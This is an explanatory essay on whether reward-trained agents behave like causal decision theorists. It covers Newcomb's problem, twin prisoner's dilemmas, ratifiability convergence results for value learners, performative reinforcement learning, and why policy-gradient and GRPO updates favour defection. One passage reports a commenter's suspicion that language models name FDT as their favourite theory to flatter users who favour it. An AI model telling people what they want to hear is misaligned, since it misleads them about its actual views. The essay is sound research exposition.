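# Do agents trained by reinforcement learning behave like causal decision theorists, and what follows for alignment if they do?

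## Newcomb-like problems, two decision theories and reward-driven training

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Under both of its standard accounts, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should take the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The two theories differ in which probabilities they use. Those in CDT reflect only what an action would cause, while those in EDT also reflect what the action would reveal about things the agent cannot influence, such as a prediction someone made about it yesterday.

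Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions, so that it gradually comes to favour the behaviour that scored well. Several researchers have argued that this procedure tends to produce agents that choose as CDT recommends. CDT and EDT pick the same action on most everyday tasks, so the claim matters mainly for a small family of puzzles in which they differ. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which involves two boxes and a predictor.

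### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

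| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whether or not the opaque box contains the million. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and leaving the $1,000 behind won't put it there. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. An agent who knows in advance what a fully informed friend would advise can follow that advice without receiving the signal.

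The argument for one-boxing is that people who took one box almost always left with a million, people who took both left with a thousand, and the only goal in the problem is money. Two-boxers reply that the comparison is unfair, since those who left with a thousand never had the chance to win a million. The same chapter compares them to people offered two buttons, "dark" and "blonde", where pressing the button that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark-haired. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it.

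Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject this kind of reply. Hair colour is outside a person's control, they would say, but the predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do, so an agent can collect the million just by predictably taking one box. The dispute is mostly about whether an agent already facing the boxes still has any control over what was predictable about it. Philosophers have not settled it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

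The two camps come close to agreeing about dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, because the disposition causes the favourable prediction. She denies only that one-boxing is rational once the prediction has been made. Training shapes dispositions, but it might not produce this one, even though CDT can recommend acquiring it in advance.

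### The same problem with a copy

A copy of an agent is easier to produce than a near-infallible predictor, at least when the agent is software. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with no communication. The payoffs used here come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), a research note about training Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on such games.

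| Your points | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| You defect | +2 | 0 |

In effect, each player decides whether to give up one point so that its copy gets two. The case for defecting is that it earns one point more whatever the copy does, and the player can't influence the copy. The case for cooperating is that two copies reading the same prompt will probably make the same choice, so each will likely get +1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's move in place of the opaque box's contents.

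A Newcomb-like problem is any choice in which the agent's action or policy is correlated with something it does not cause. Everitt and colleagues think such choices are fairly common. Employers guess whether an employee will be trustworthy, and parents guess what their children intend. These guesses need only be somewhat better than chance to matter if the stakes are high. AI systems are more exposed to such problems than people, since a predictor may be able to read their source code. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, adds that successful software normally exists in many copies, and that copies which act more autonomously than today's programs will face each other's decisions more often.

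### Two expected values

Write a for an action, s for the facts that the action cannot affect (the contents of the box, the copy's move), and u(s, a) for the payoff. The two theories then recommend the action that maximises, respectively:

EDT: E[u | a] = Σ P(s | a) · u(s, a)

CDT: E[u | do(a)] = Σ P(s) · u(s, a)

Both sums run over the possible states s and differ only in the probability they give each state. EDT uses the probability of the state given that the agent does a, while CDT uses the probability the agent had before considering a. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus of causes, means imagining that the action is set from outside rather than by whatever normally produces it, so it provides no evidence about its own causes. Other formulations of CDT exist, but they give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

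Now take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT takes one box by a wide margin. CDT needs a different input, the agent's probability p that the opaque box is full, which stays the same for both choices:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

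Under CDT, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. EDT takes accuracy into account and, with these amounts, favors one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that E[u | a] is the right estimate of how well things went once the agent has acted, but they disagree about whether to use it to choose the action. The numbers CDT uses to compare actions are therefore not forecasts of the payoff. Oesterheld notes that a two-boxer who has just asked for both boxes should believe that she will probably get only $1,000.

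The twin prisoner's dilemma gives a similar result. If q is the probability that the copy does whatever the agent does, EDT values cooperation at 2q − 1 and defection at 2(1 − q), so it recommends cooperating when q is above three quarters. CDT recommends defecting by a margin of one point no matter how likely the copy is to cooperate. EDT's answer depends on how much evidence the agent's move provides about the copy's. If the agent already knew exactly how inclined it was to cooperate, its own move would give it no new evidence, and EDT would also recommend defecting. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

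EDT also has an awkward case, which explains why most of the newer theories are not simply versions of it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of the lesion, so an agent following standard EDT would abstain, even though abstaining would not lower its risk of cancer. An agent following CDT would smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a decision theory under which an agent would smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent following their functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of the decision procedure that it shares with its copies and its predictors' models of it. The agent takes one box because the predictor's model gives the same output as the agent, and it cooperates with a twin in the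 prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. It smokes because the lesion doesn't run the procedure.

Updatelessness is a separate property. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even when a later observation shows that another action would now be better for it. Suppose an agent sees the million in the opaque box before choosing. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that an EDT agent would then take both boxes, whereas an updateless agent would still leave the $1,000, because a policy of leaving it was better at the outset.

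### How training by reward works

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an action is one draw from those probabilities. In a language model, the weights determine the probabilities of the next piece of text, and a whole answer is a long series of draws. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. The reward is the attempt's score, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy after them. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2*, the technical report on an earlier model in the Kimi series, describes such a stage, in which the model improves by interacting with real and synthetic environments.

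The learner also has to explore. If it only took the action it currently rates highest, it would never learn that another action earns more reward. A common method is to take the top-rated action most of the time and some other action with a small probability ε. Another is to give every action a probability that rises with its rating, and to favour higher-rated actions more strongly as training goes on.

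Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in what they adjust. A value-learning agent keeps an estimate, usually written Q, of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. After each attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a reward of 10 moves an estimate of 6 to 6.4. The agent then favours the actions with the highest estimates. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without needing a table of estimates. It samples some actions, compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average over several attempts at the same prompt, and makes the action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, which come up often in the literature on language models, are all policy-gradient methods.

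Either way, the learner compares actions drawn from its current policy. Normally this makes no difference, because the reward depends only on the action and the situation. In a Newcomb-like environment, the reward can also depend on the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of such cases and a simple version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action will be drawn. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, two-boxing earns 10p + 5, and the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p.

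| Probability p of one-boxing | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, two-boxing earns 5 more. The last column gives the self-play reward, the average a policy earns when predictors and copies respond to that same policy, and it is highest for the policy that never two-boxes. This is again the philosophers' distinction between act and disposition, but here both sides are expressed in numbers, and a learning algorithm has to respond either to the differences within a row or to the last column. An algorithm that compares the actions within a row is making the same comparison as CDT.

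### What "the agent is a causal decision theorist" can mean

People who say that reinforcement learning produces causal decision theorists may have any of these claims in mind:

- Training settles where CDT would. This is a statement about a learning algorithm and the policies it can end up with.
- The trained agent makes CDT's choices in Newcomb-like problems, including ones unlike anything it met in training.
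- The agent reasons causally when it deliberates. It asks what its action would bring about and sets aside what the action would indicate.
- The agent endorses CDT when someone asks which decision theory is correct.

The mathematical results concern the policies that training converges to. Bell and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if a value-learning agent converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is a best response, given that the agent is following that policy. The theorem applies even to an agent that consists only of a table of two numbers. Such an agent can end up two-boxing every time, but it would be odd to say that it reasoned its way to that choice or held a view about it.

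The choices of more capable systems can also be a poor guide to their reasoning. A model might defect against its copy out of habit, or because it follows EDT and knows its own inclinations well. In one transcript from the start of the Kimi training, two instances of the same model each ran a market stall and had to choose between holding the standard price and slashing it. The model first worked out that slashing dominates. Then it noticed that the other vendor was identical to it, went back and forth several times, and held the price. A scorer who looked only at the choice would have recorded a cooperator and missed that the model had first argued for defecting.

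The decision theory a model endorses is even less direct evidence of whether it behaves like a causal decision theorist. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recalls an informal test from June 2025 in which every language model chose to one-box, and reports a similar finding for models current in early 2026. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked for their favourite decision theory, each named FDT in 100 samples out of 100. If endorsement were all that mattered, the claim would look plainly wrong for those two models. One commenter on the note doubted that such answers mean much, arguing that people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it and a model may be telling them what they want to hear. That worry seems reasonable, but it doesn't show what the models would do if real reward were at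 stake.

So an argument from what learning algorithms converge to needs further premises before it supports conclusions about how a language model will behave after deployment. Either the training must contain Newcomb-like situations of the right kind, or the model must choose its actions in order to score well, as a "reward-seeker" does. Whatever the model learns must also carry over to new cases. Each of these premises is partly empirical.

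### Why most training data cannot settle it

If the action carries no information about anything except what it causes, P(s | a) equals P(s), so the two formulas above are identical and CDT and EDT recommend the same action. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT recommends it too. This condition holds for chess and Go programs, since the board has no information about the player beyond the moves it has made. It also holds for a model that writes a program for a fixed set of tests, because the tests do not depend on what anyone predicted the model would write.

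On tasks like these, a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner of equal skill would give the same answers and collect the same rewards, so the updates would favor neither style of reasoning. A developer could train a model on a billion such episodes without learning which theory it would follow against a copy of itself. Oesterheld thinks the differences between the theories are probably inconsequential in most situations. If he is right, a model's decision theory is likely to come from a narrow part of its training, either the minority of episodes where it deals with copies or predictors, or the arguments and habits it absorbed from human writing.

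The minority can include everyday problems. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose its maker picks a style at random each morning and compares the results. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving will presumably do better, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. The maker then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, which makes journeys much longer and removes part of the safety gain. The maker could not have predicted this from the daily comparisons.

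## What value-learning agents can converge to

In the self-driving example, other drivers respond to the policy that the maker ships, whatever the car happens to do on a given day. Bell and colleagues model situations like this as Newcomblike decision processes (NDPs). An NDP extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, a rule for the next state, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a Markov decision process, the agent's policy affects what happens only through the actions it produces. In an NDP, both rules also take the policy π as an input:

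next state: T(s, a, π)

reward: R(s, a, s′, π)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Whatever a predictor or a copy knows about the agent enters through π. The environment can respond to π in any way, which is one reason not to treat these problems simply as games. In game theory, the other players choose their best responses, and most people probably don't reason that carefully about car crashes. The two rules also cover actions that the policy never takes, so they define what an agent that always one-boxes would earn by two-boxing.

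In the version of Newcomb's problem from the previous section, that answer is 15. An agent that one-boxes with probability p would earn 10p by one-boxing and 5 more by two-boxing, and yet the best policy is p = 1, with an average of 10. Nothing like this can happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where no action ever beats the best policy in its own state. (If the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem turns back into an ordinary Markov decision process.)

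Most of the examples have one state and one decision per episode. Bell and colleagues also assume, for most of their results, that the environment is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the environment's response only slightly. They think this is realistic because a predictor who can't read exact probabilities out of an agent's code can still estimate them by running the code many times, and her estimate will shift gradually as the policy shifts.

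### Ratifiable policies

Write q_π(a | s) for the true expected reward of taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π and the agent goes on following π afterwards. The value-learning agent's estimate Q is an attempt to learn this number. Two definitions use it:

- A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π of all the available actions.
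- A policy is weakly ratifiable if, in each state, all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same q_π. An action that it never takes may be better.

Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in this Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing has the higher q_π for every value of p. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable, but only because any policy that always takes the same action meets the weak condition.

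The convergence theorem from the previous section, proved by Bell and colleagues, applies to learners that are greedy in the limit and whose values are accurate in the limit. A learner is greedy in the limit if the probability that it takes any action other than a top-rated one shrinks to zero. Its values are accurate in the limit if, whenever its policy converges to some π, its value estimates converge to q_π. If such a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable on every state the learner keeps visiting.

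The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that still takes some inferior action with positive probability, and that this action is worse than the best one by δ. The estimates are accurate in the limit, so the estimated gap eventually stays at or above δ/2. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes the inferior action with probability approaching zero, which contradicts the assumption. In Newcomb's problem, a learner whose policy hovered around p = 0.8 would come to value one-boxing at about 8 and two-boxing at about 13, so its policy would not stay near 0.8 for long.

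Simple learners can meet the accuracy condition fairly easily. It holds in any continuous NDP for an agent that stores a separate estimate for each state and action, if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Several standard update rules qualify, including Q-learning and SARSA. If the agent stops exploring too soon, its estimates may be wrong for actions it no longer takes, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. For example, an agent that stopped two-boxing after a few unlucky tries could end up one-boxing permanently.

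Even weak ratifiability can conflict with earning the most reward. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability x. Either action earns a reward of −100(x − ½)², and the first earns an additional 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200, because raising x further lowers the squared term by more than it increases the expected bonus. But at any given x, the first action earns 1 more than the second, so a learner with accurate values cannot converge to a mixture of the two.

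Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Holding the environment fixed at its response to a policy π leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which has one or more best policies. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if it is one of them. Without continuity, there may be no such policy. For example, a traveller hides in one of two cities from a pursuer who always goes to the city where the traveller is more likely to be, and to the first city in a tie. Whatever the traveller's probabilities are, the pursuer is certain to be in one city, so the only best policy is to go to the other with certainty. But the pursuer would respond to that policy by going there too, so no policy is strongly ratifiable.

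### Where learners settle and where they don't

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists, and whether it does depends largely on how it explores. An ε-greedy learner departs from its top-rated action only with the small probability ε. A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is a "temperature" that falls during training, so the learner gradually concentrates on its top-rated action. The table gives the average rewards of the ratifiable and the best policies in five problems, along with what Bell and colleagues proved, simulated or conjectured.

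| Problem | Ratifiable policy | Best policy | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box (5) | Always one-box (10) | Proved: a learner that keeps exploring cannot converge to the best policy |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability ½ (5) | The same | Proved: ε-greedy learners that keep exploring never converge |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability ⅔ (6.67) | The same | Simulated: softmax learners get there if they cool slowly |
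| Repellor Problem | Each action with probability ⅓ (2.03) | The same | Proved: softmax learners that keep exploring almost surely never converge |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability ⅓ (−3) | Any one move, always (0) | Conjectured: slow-cooling softmax learners don't converge |

Death in Damascus comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man knows that Death will look for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death has already chosen the city by predicting where he will be. He dies if they are in the same city. In the NDP version, survival is worth 10 and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability q, his expected reward is 10(1 − q) in Aleppo and 10q in Damascus. These are equal only at q = ½, so this is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best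 one, since a man who always goes to the same city always dies. An ε-greedy learner can't converge to this policy because it always chooses one city with much higher probability than the other, and the theorem rules out convergence to any other policy.

In the asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so Aleppo earns 10 − 5q while Damascus still earns 10q. These are equal at q = ⅔, which is again both ratifiable and best. Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners on this problem for 5,000 rounds each, with a temperature that fell as n^(−α) in round n, so a higher α meant faster cooling. They did 20,000 runs for each value of α tested and counted a run as successful if it ended with an estimate of at least 5.5 for Aleppo. This threshold separates an agent that always goes to Aleppo, which earns 5 there, from one that mixes correctly, which earns 6.67. The learners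 succeeded reliably when the cooling was slow enough, and the success rate had a kink at α = 0.5 that persisted with 510,000 runs per setting near that value. Someone who considers only Newcomb's problem could easily miss that ordinary value learning can find the best policy in an environment that predicts the agent's choices.

The Repellor Problem shows that slow cooling is not always enough for a learner to converge. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and the expected reward for each action includes the probability of the next one. When all three probabilities are at least a quarter, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability and is about five times that probability near the even mixture. If one action drifts up to 34%, it earns more than the others, the learner rates it higher, and its probability rises further. The learner therefore moves away from the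 even mixture, which is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner with a temperature falling to zero almost surely never converges on this problem, as long as it explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. They built the problem to have this property, and the proof doesn't show how common such environments are.

Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is less contrived. The opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent does, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues suspect that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, but they could not prove it, and their evidence is five simulated runs. They also believe, again without proof, that even the long-run shares of rock, paper and scissors never settle for an ε-greedy learner. Their plot of how those shares should move has no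 apparent resting point, and in five runs with ε = 0.01 the favourite move kept changing, with each cycle taking longer than the one before.

Failing to converge might benefit the agent in that game. The agent and its opponent win equally often, so the agent loses an average of 4.5 points per decisive round. The even mixture, which is the ratifiable policy, produces the most decisive rounds and is therefore the worst policy available, at −3 points per round. A learner that always strongly favours one action, even if that action changes over time, mostly draws with its opponent and loses very little.

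### Shares of actions when the policy keeps moving

A learner can switch policy forever and still take each action a stable share of the time. For one-state problems and learners whose exploration fades out, such as ε-greedy ones, Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on the possible long-run shares:

- All the actions that keep a positive share must earn the same when the agent plays each of them all the time.
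- If several actions keep a positive share, then whichever of them the agent is mostly playing, some other action must look at least as good.
- Suppose the agent tries an action infinitely often but its share falls to zero, and suppose these tries mostly happen while the agent is playing one of the actions that keep a share. Then the dropped action must look no better than a surviving one during at least some of that play, or it must earn less than the survivors once the agent plays it all the time.

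Bell and colleagues don't apply these conditions to Newcomb's problem, but the conditions allow an agent to converge to one-boxing there. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the two actions can't both keep a positive share of the agent's choices. Two-boxing can drop out because, although it earns more while the agent is one-boxing (15 against 10), it earns only 5 once the agent adopts it.

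Suppose an ε-greedy learner rates each action by its average past reward and currently favours one-boxing, with a rating close to 10. When it tries two-boxing, it earns about 15, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so the learner earns about 5 in the next round. This lowers the average reward for two-boxing to about 10, and after a round or so the learner goes back to one-boxing. Each exploratory try thus leads to roughly one more round of two-boxing. With 1% exploration, the learner takes both boxes in about 2% of rounds, and this share approaches zero as exploration fades.

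Such a learner one-boxes almost all the time and earns nearly 10 a round. This doesn't violate the theorem, because its policy never converges. Another learner with the same algorithm but a low initial rating for one-boxing would favour two-boxing from the start, earn almost nothing when it tried one-boxing, and keep two-boxing. So a value learner that keeps exploring ends up two-boxing if its policy converges, but its policy need not converge.

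### How close ratifiability is to CDT

In a one-state NDP, q_π(a) is the CDT formula from the previous section, E[u | do(a)] = Σ P(s) · u(s, a), where P(s) is the probability of each prediction, or of each move by the copy, when the agent follows π. A strongly ratifiable policy therefore takes only actions that CDT would recommend to an agent with accurate beliefs about its own policy. If one action is causally better whatever the prediction or the copy's move, as in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT recommends that action regardless of the agent's policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take it.

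Without a dominant action, it is less clear what CDT recommends. If the man in Damascus decides to go to Aleppo, his decision is evidence that Death is going there, so Damascus looks better. If he decides to stay, Aleppo looks better for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this decision instability and treats it as an open problem for CDT. If the man can flip a coin that Death can't predict, the coin flip is ratifiable. Philosophers dispute whether this settles what he should do, since he may still see that the other city would be better once the coin lands. A learning algorithm avoids part of the puzzle because its output is already a set of probabilities.

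The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as part of evidential decision theory. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. Jeffrey distinguished the decision from the act it selects, and required that the act still have the highest expected value given the beliefs the agent would have after deciding. Bell and colleagues' setup already contains this distinction, since the policy is the decision and the sampled action is the act. Jeffrey wanted an evidential theory that recommends two-boxing, and his reasoning is close to the tickle defence, in that an agent that already knows its decision learns little more from the act. He later conceded that evidential and causal decision theory still disagree in some cases, and the philosopher James Joyce argued that the motivation for ratifiability is causal after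 all. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) notes that critics consider such attempts to reconcile the two theories to have failed, though a more recent theory of deliberation by Simon Huttegger again brings their recommendations together. A learner that has converged to two-boxing therefore behaves as both CDT and Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory recommend.

There is a close link to game theory too. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Games often have several of these. In the Coordination Game that Bell and colleagues use, both players get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. There are three ratifiable policies:

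- always a, which earns 2
- always b, which earns 1
- a with probability ⅓, which earns ⅔

The theorem permits all three. Some philosophers would choose among them by degree of ratifiability, meaning the margin by which an option beats its alternative given that the agent takes it. The margin is 2 for a and 1 for b, so they would favor a. But a learner with a poor start could converge to b, and trying a would then earn no reward.

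Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents should care about ratifiability at all. Andy Egan described an assassin who is about to pull the trigger but knows that doing so would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Egan objected that CDT ignores this evidence, and defenders answered that a version of CDT with a ratifiability requirement takes it into account. For cases where no single option is ratifiable, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce held that deliberation can end in a probability distribution over options. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood rejected this because they think deliberation should end in a choice. These disagreements don't affect the theorem, which is about what algorithms converge to, but they do affect whether we should want algorithms to converge there.

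### Retraining, planning and the methods left open

A separate line of work arrived at nearly the same condition by studying practical problems such as recommender systems, whose users change their behaviour in response to the recommendations. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state meets this definition. They study repeated retraining, in which a developer deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, finds the best policy for the changed environment, and deploys that. In Newcomb's problem, plain retraining would reach two-boxing in one step, because two-boxing is better for any fixed contents of the box.

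Mandal and colleagues prove that a regularised form of retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment doesn't respond too sharply to changes in the policy. Their result covers problems small enough to represent in a table, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends it to environments with a linear structure. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the limit on how sharply the environment responds and lets the learner draw a policy at random for each episode. A suitable algorithm then always reaches a weaker, local kind of stability, which weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state. Full stability isn't always possible. In one of the paper's examples, every mixture of policies leaves a gap that doesn't shrink to zero.

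Stable policies can earn less than the best ones here too. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for pursuing stable but suboptimal policies by repeated retraining. Mandal cites two papers from 2025 with algorithms that converge to the best policy under extra regularity conditions. So the gap between stable and best policies comes from the learning method and the comparison it makes, and a developer who knows about it can sometimes choose a different method.

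Planning over whole policies is another way to close it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computes the value of each candidate policy, using the worst case wherever it has no basis for assigning probabilities, and then draws an action from the best one. In a Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, it one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two-boxes below that, which is optimal. It also finds the best policies in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game. This is weak evidence about training, though, because the programmers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn in these problems.

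The theorem of Bell and colleagues covers only model-free value learners, which estimate the worth of actions without building a model of the environment, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general produces causal decision theorists. Most of the supporting results are for agents that store their estimates in a table. A neural network can replace the table only if its estimates also become accurate, which the theorem assumes but doesn't prove. The conditions on long-run shares apply only to problems with one state. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in the simulations convergence was often slow even on these very simple problems. Bell and colleagues leave model-based and policy-gradient methods to future work. Policy-gradient methods include the algorithms commonly used to train language models.

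## Why policy-gradient training pushes towards defection

Policy-gradient methods push towards the same ratifiable policies as value learning, and a short calculation shows why.

### The missing term

Write J for the self-play reward of a policy π with weights θ. In a problem with one decision, J is the average of the reward R(a, π) over the actions that the policy draws:

J(θ) = Σ π(a) · R(a, π)

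The weights enter this formula twice. They set the probability π(a) of each action, and they also affect the reward for each action, because predictors and copies respond to π. By the product rule, the gradient of J, meaning the change in weights that raises J fastest, has two terms:

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) · R(a, π) + Σ π(a) · ∇R(a, π)

The first sum, the action term, moves probability towards actions with higher reward while holding the behaviour of predictors and copies fixed. The second sum, the response term, accounts for how their behaviour changes with the policy π. In an ordinary task nothing responds to π, so the response term is zero and the action term is the whole gradient.

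REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates the gradient by sampling. It draws an action, observes the reward r, and moves the weights in the direction r · ∇log π(a). Since π(a) · ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), these moves average out to the action term only. The update uses the reward as a recorded number, which contains no information about what the reward would have been under different weights. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its average.

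In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive the full gradient for multi-step tasks where the policy can also affect which state comes next. Their formula contains the standard term, a term for the shift in rewards and a term for the shift in transitions.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a model cooperates with probability p, and so does its copy. With the payoffs used earlier (+1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, +2 and −1 otherwise), the averages are:

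- cooperating: p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1
- defecting: p · 2 + (1 − p) · 0 = 2p
- self-play reward: p · (2p − 1) + (1 − p) · 2p = p

The best policy is therefore to always cooperate. When training adjusts p, the true slope of the self-play reward is the sum of the action term and the response term. The action term is (2p − 1) − 2p = −1. The response term is +2, because a small increase in p raises the reward for either action by twice as much. The true slope is therefore +1, but the estimator includes only the action term, so its estimate has the wrong sign at every value of p, though the size is correct. Training therefore lowers p, even though raising it would increase everyone's reward.

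A network usually produces p through a softmax, which multiplies all these slopes by p(1 − p), so the push towards defection is strongest at p = ½ and very weak near 0 and 1. A model that almost always cooperates changes slowly at first, because it seldom samples a defection that training could reinforce.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* suggests a version with reward 10p − x, where p is the probability of one-boxing and x is 1 if the model takes one box and 0 if it takes both. The self-play reward is 9p, which is highest when the model always one-boxes. But all samples at the same weights share the same p, so the samples that take one box get 1 less reward than those that take both. Training therefore favours two-boxing. The action term is −1 and the response term is +10.

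In the twin game, the copy's move b is also drawn from π, so the response term is the average of u(a, b) · ∇log π(b), where u(a, b) is the agent's payoff. The full gradient would therefore also reinforce the copy's move according to the agent's payoff. Training on both players' games doesn't do this, because it reinforces each player's move according to that player's own payoff. Another commenter described the problem as one of labelling, because several samples from the model affect the reward but the training procedure treats only some of them as actions.

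### A GRPO group of sixteen

In GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. In the set-up of the Kimi note, each of 16 samples plays against the other 15 and receives its average score. Suppose 8 of them cooperate:

- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages (8 · 2 + 7 · 0) / 15 = 16/15.
- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages (7 · 1 − 8 · 1) / 15 = −1/15.

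The group's average is ½, so every defector is 17/30 above it and every cooperator is 17/30 below. Training makes the defecting answers more likely and the cooperating ones less likely. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Defectors outscore cooperators by 17/15 points in any mixed group of 16, however many cooperate. The gap is more than the one point derived above because no sample plays against itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. The note also gives a formula for other prisoner's dilemma payoffs and group sizes, and a defector never scores below a cooperator from the same group.

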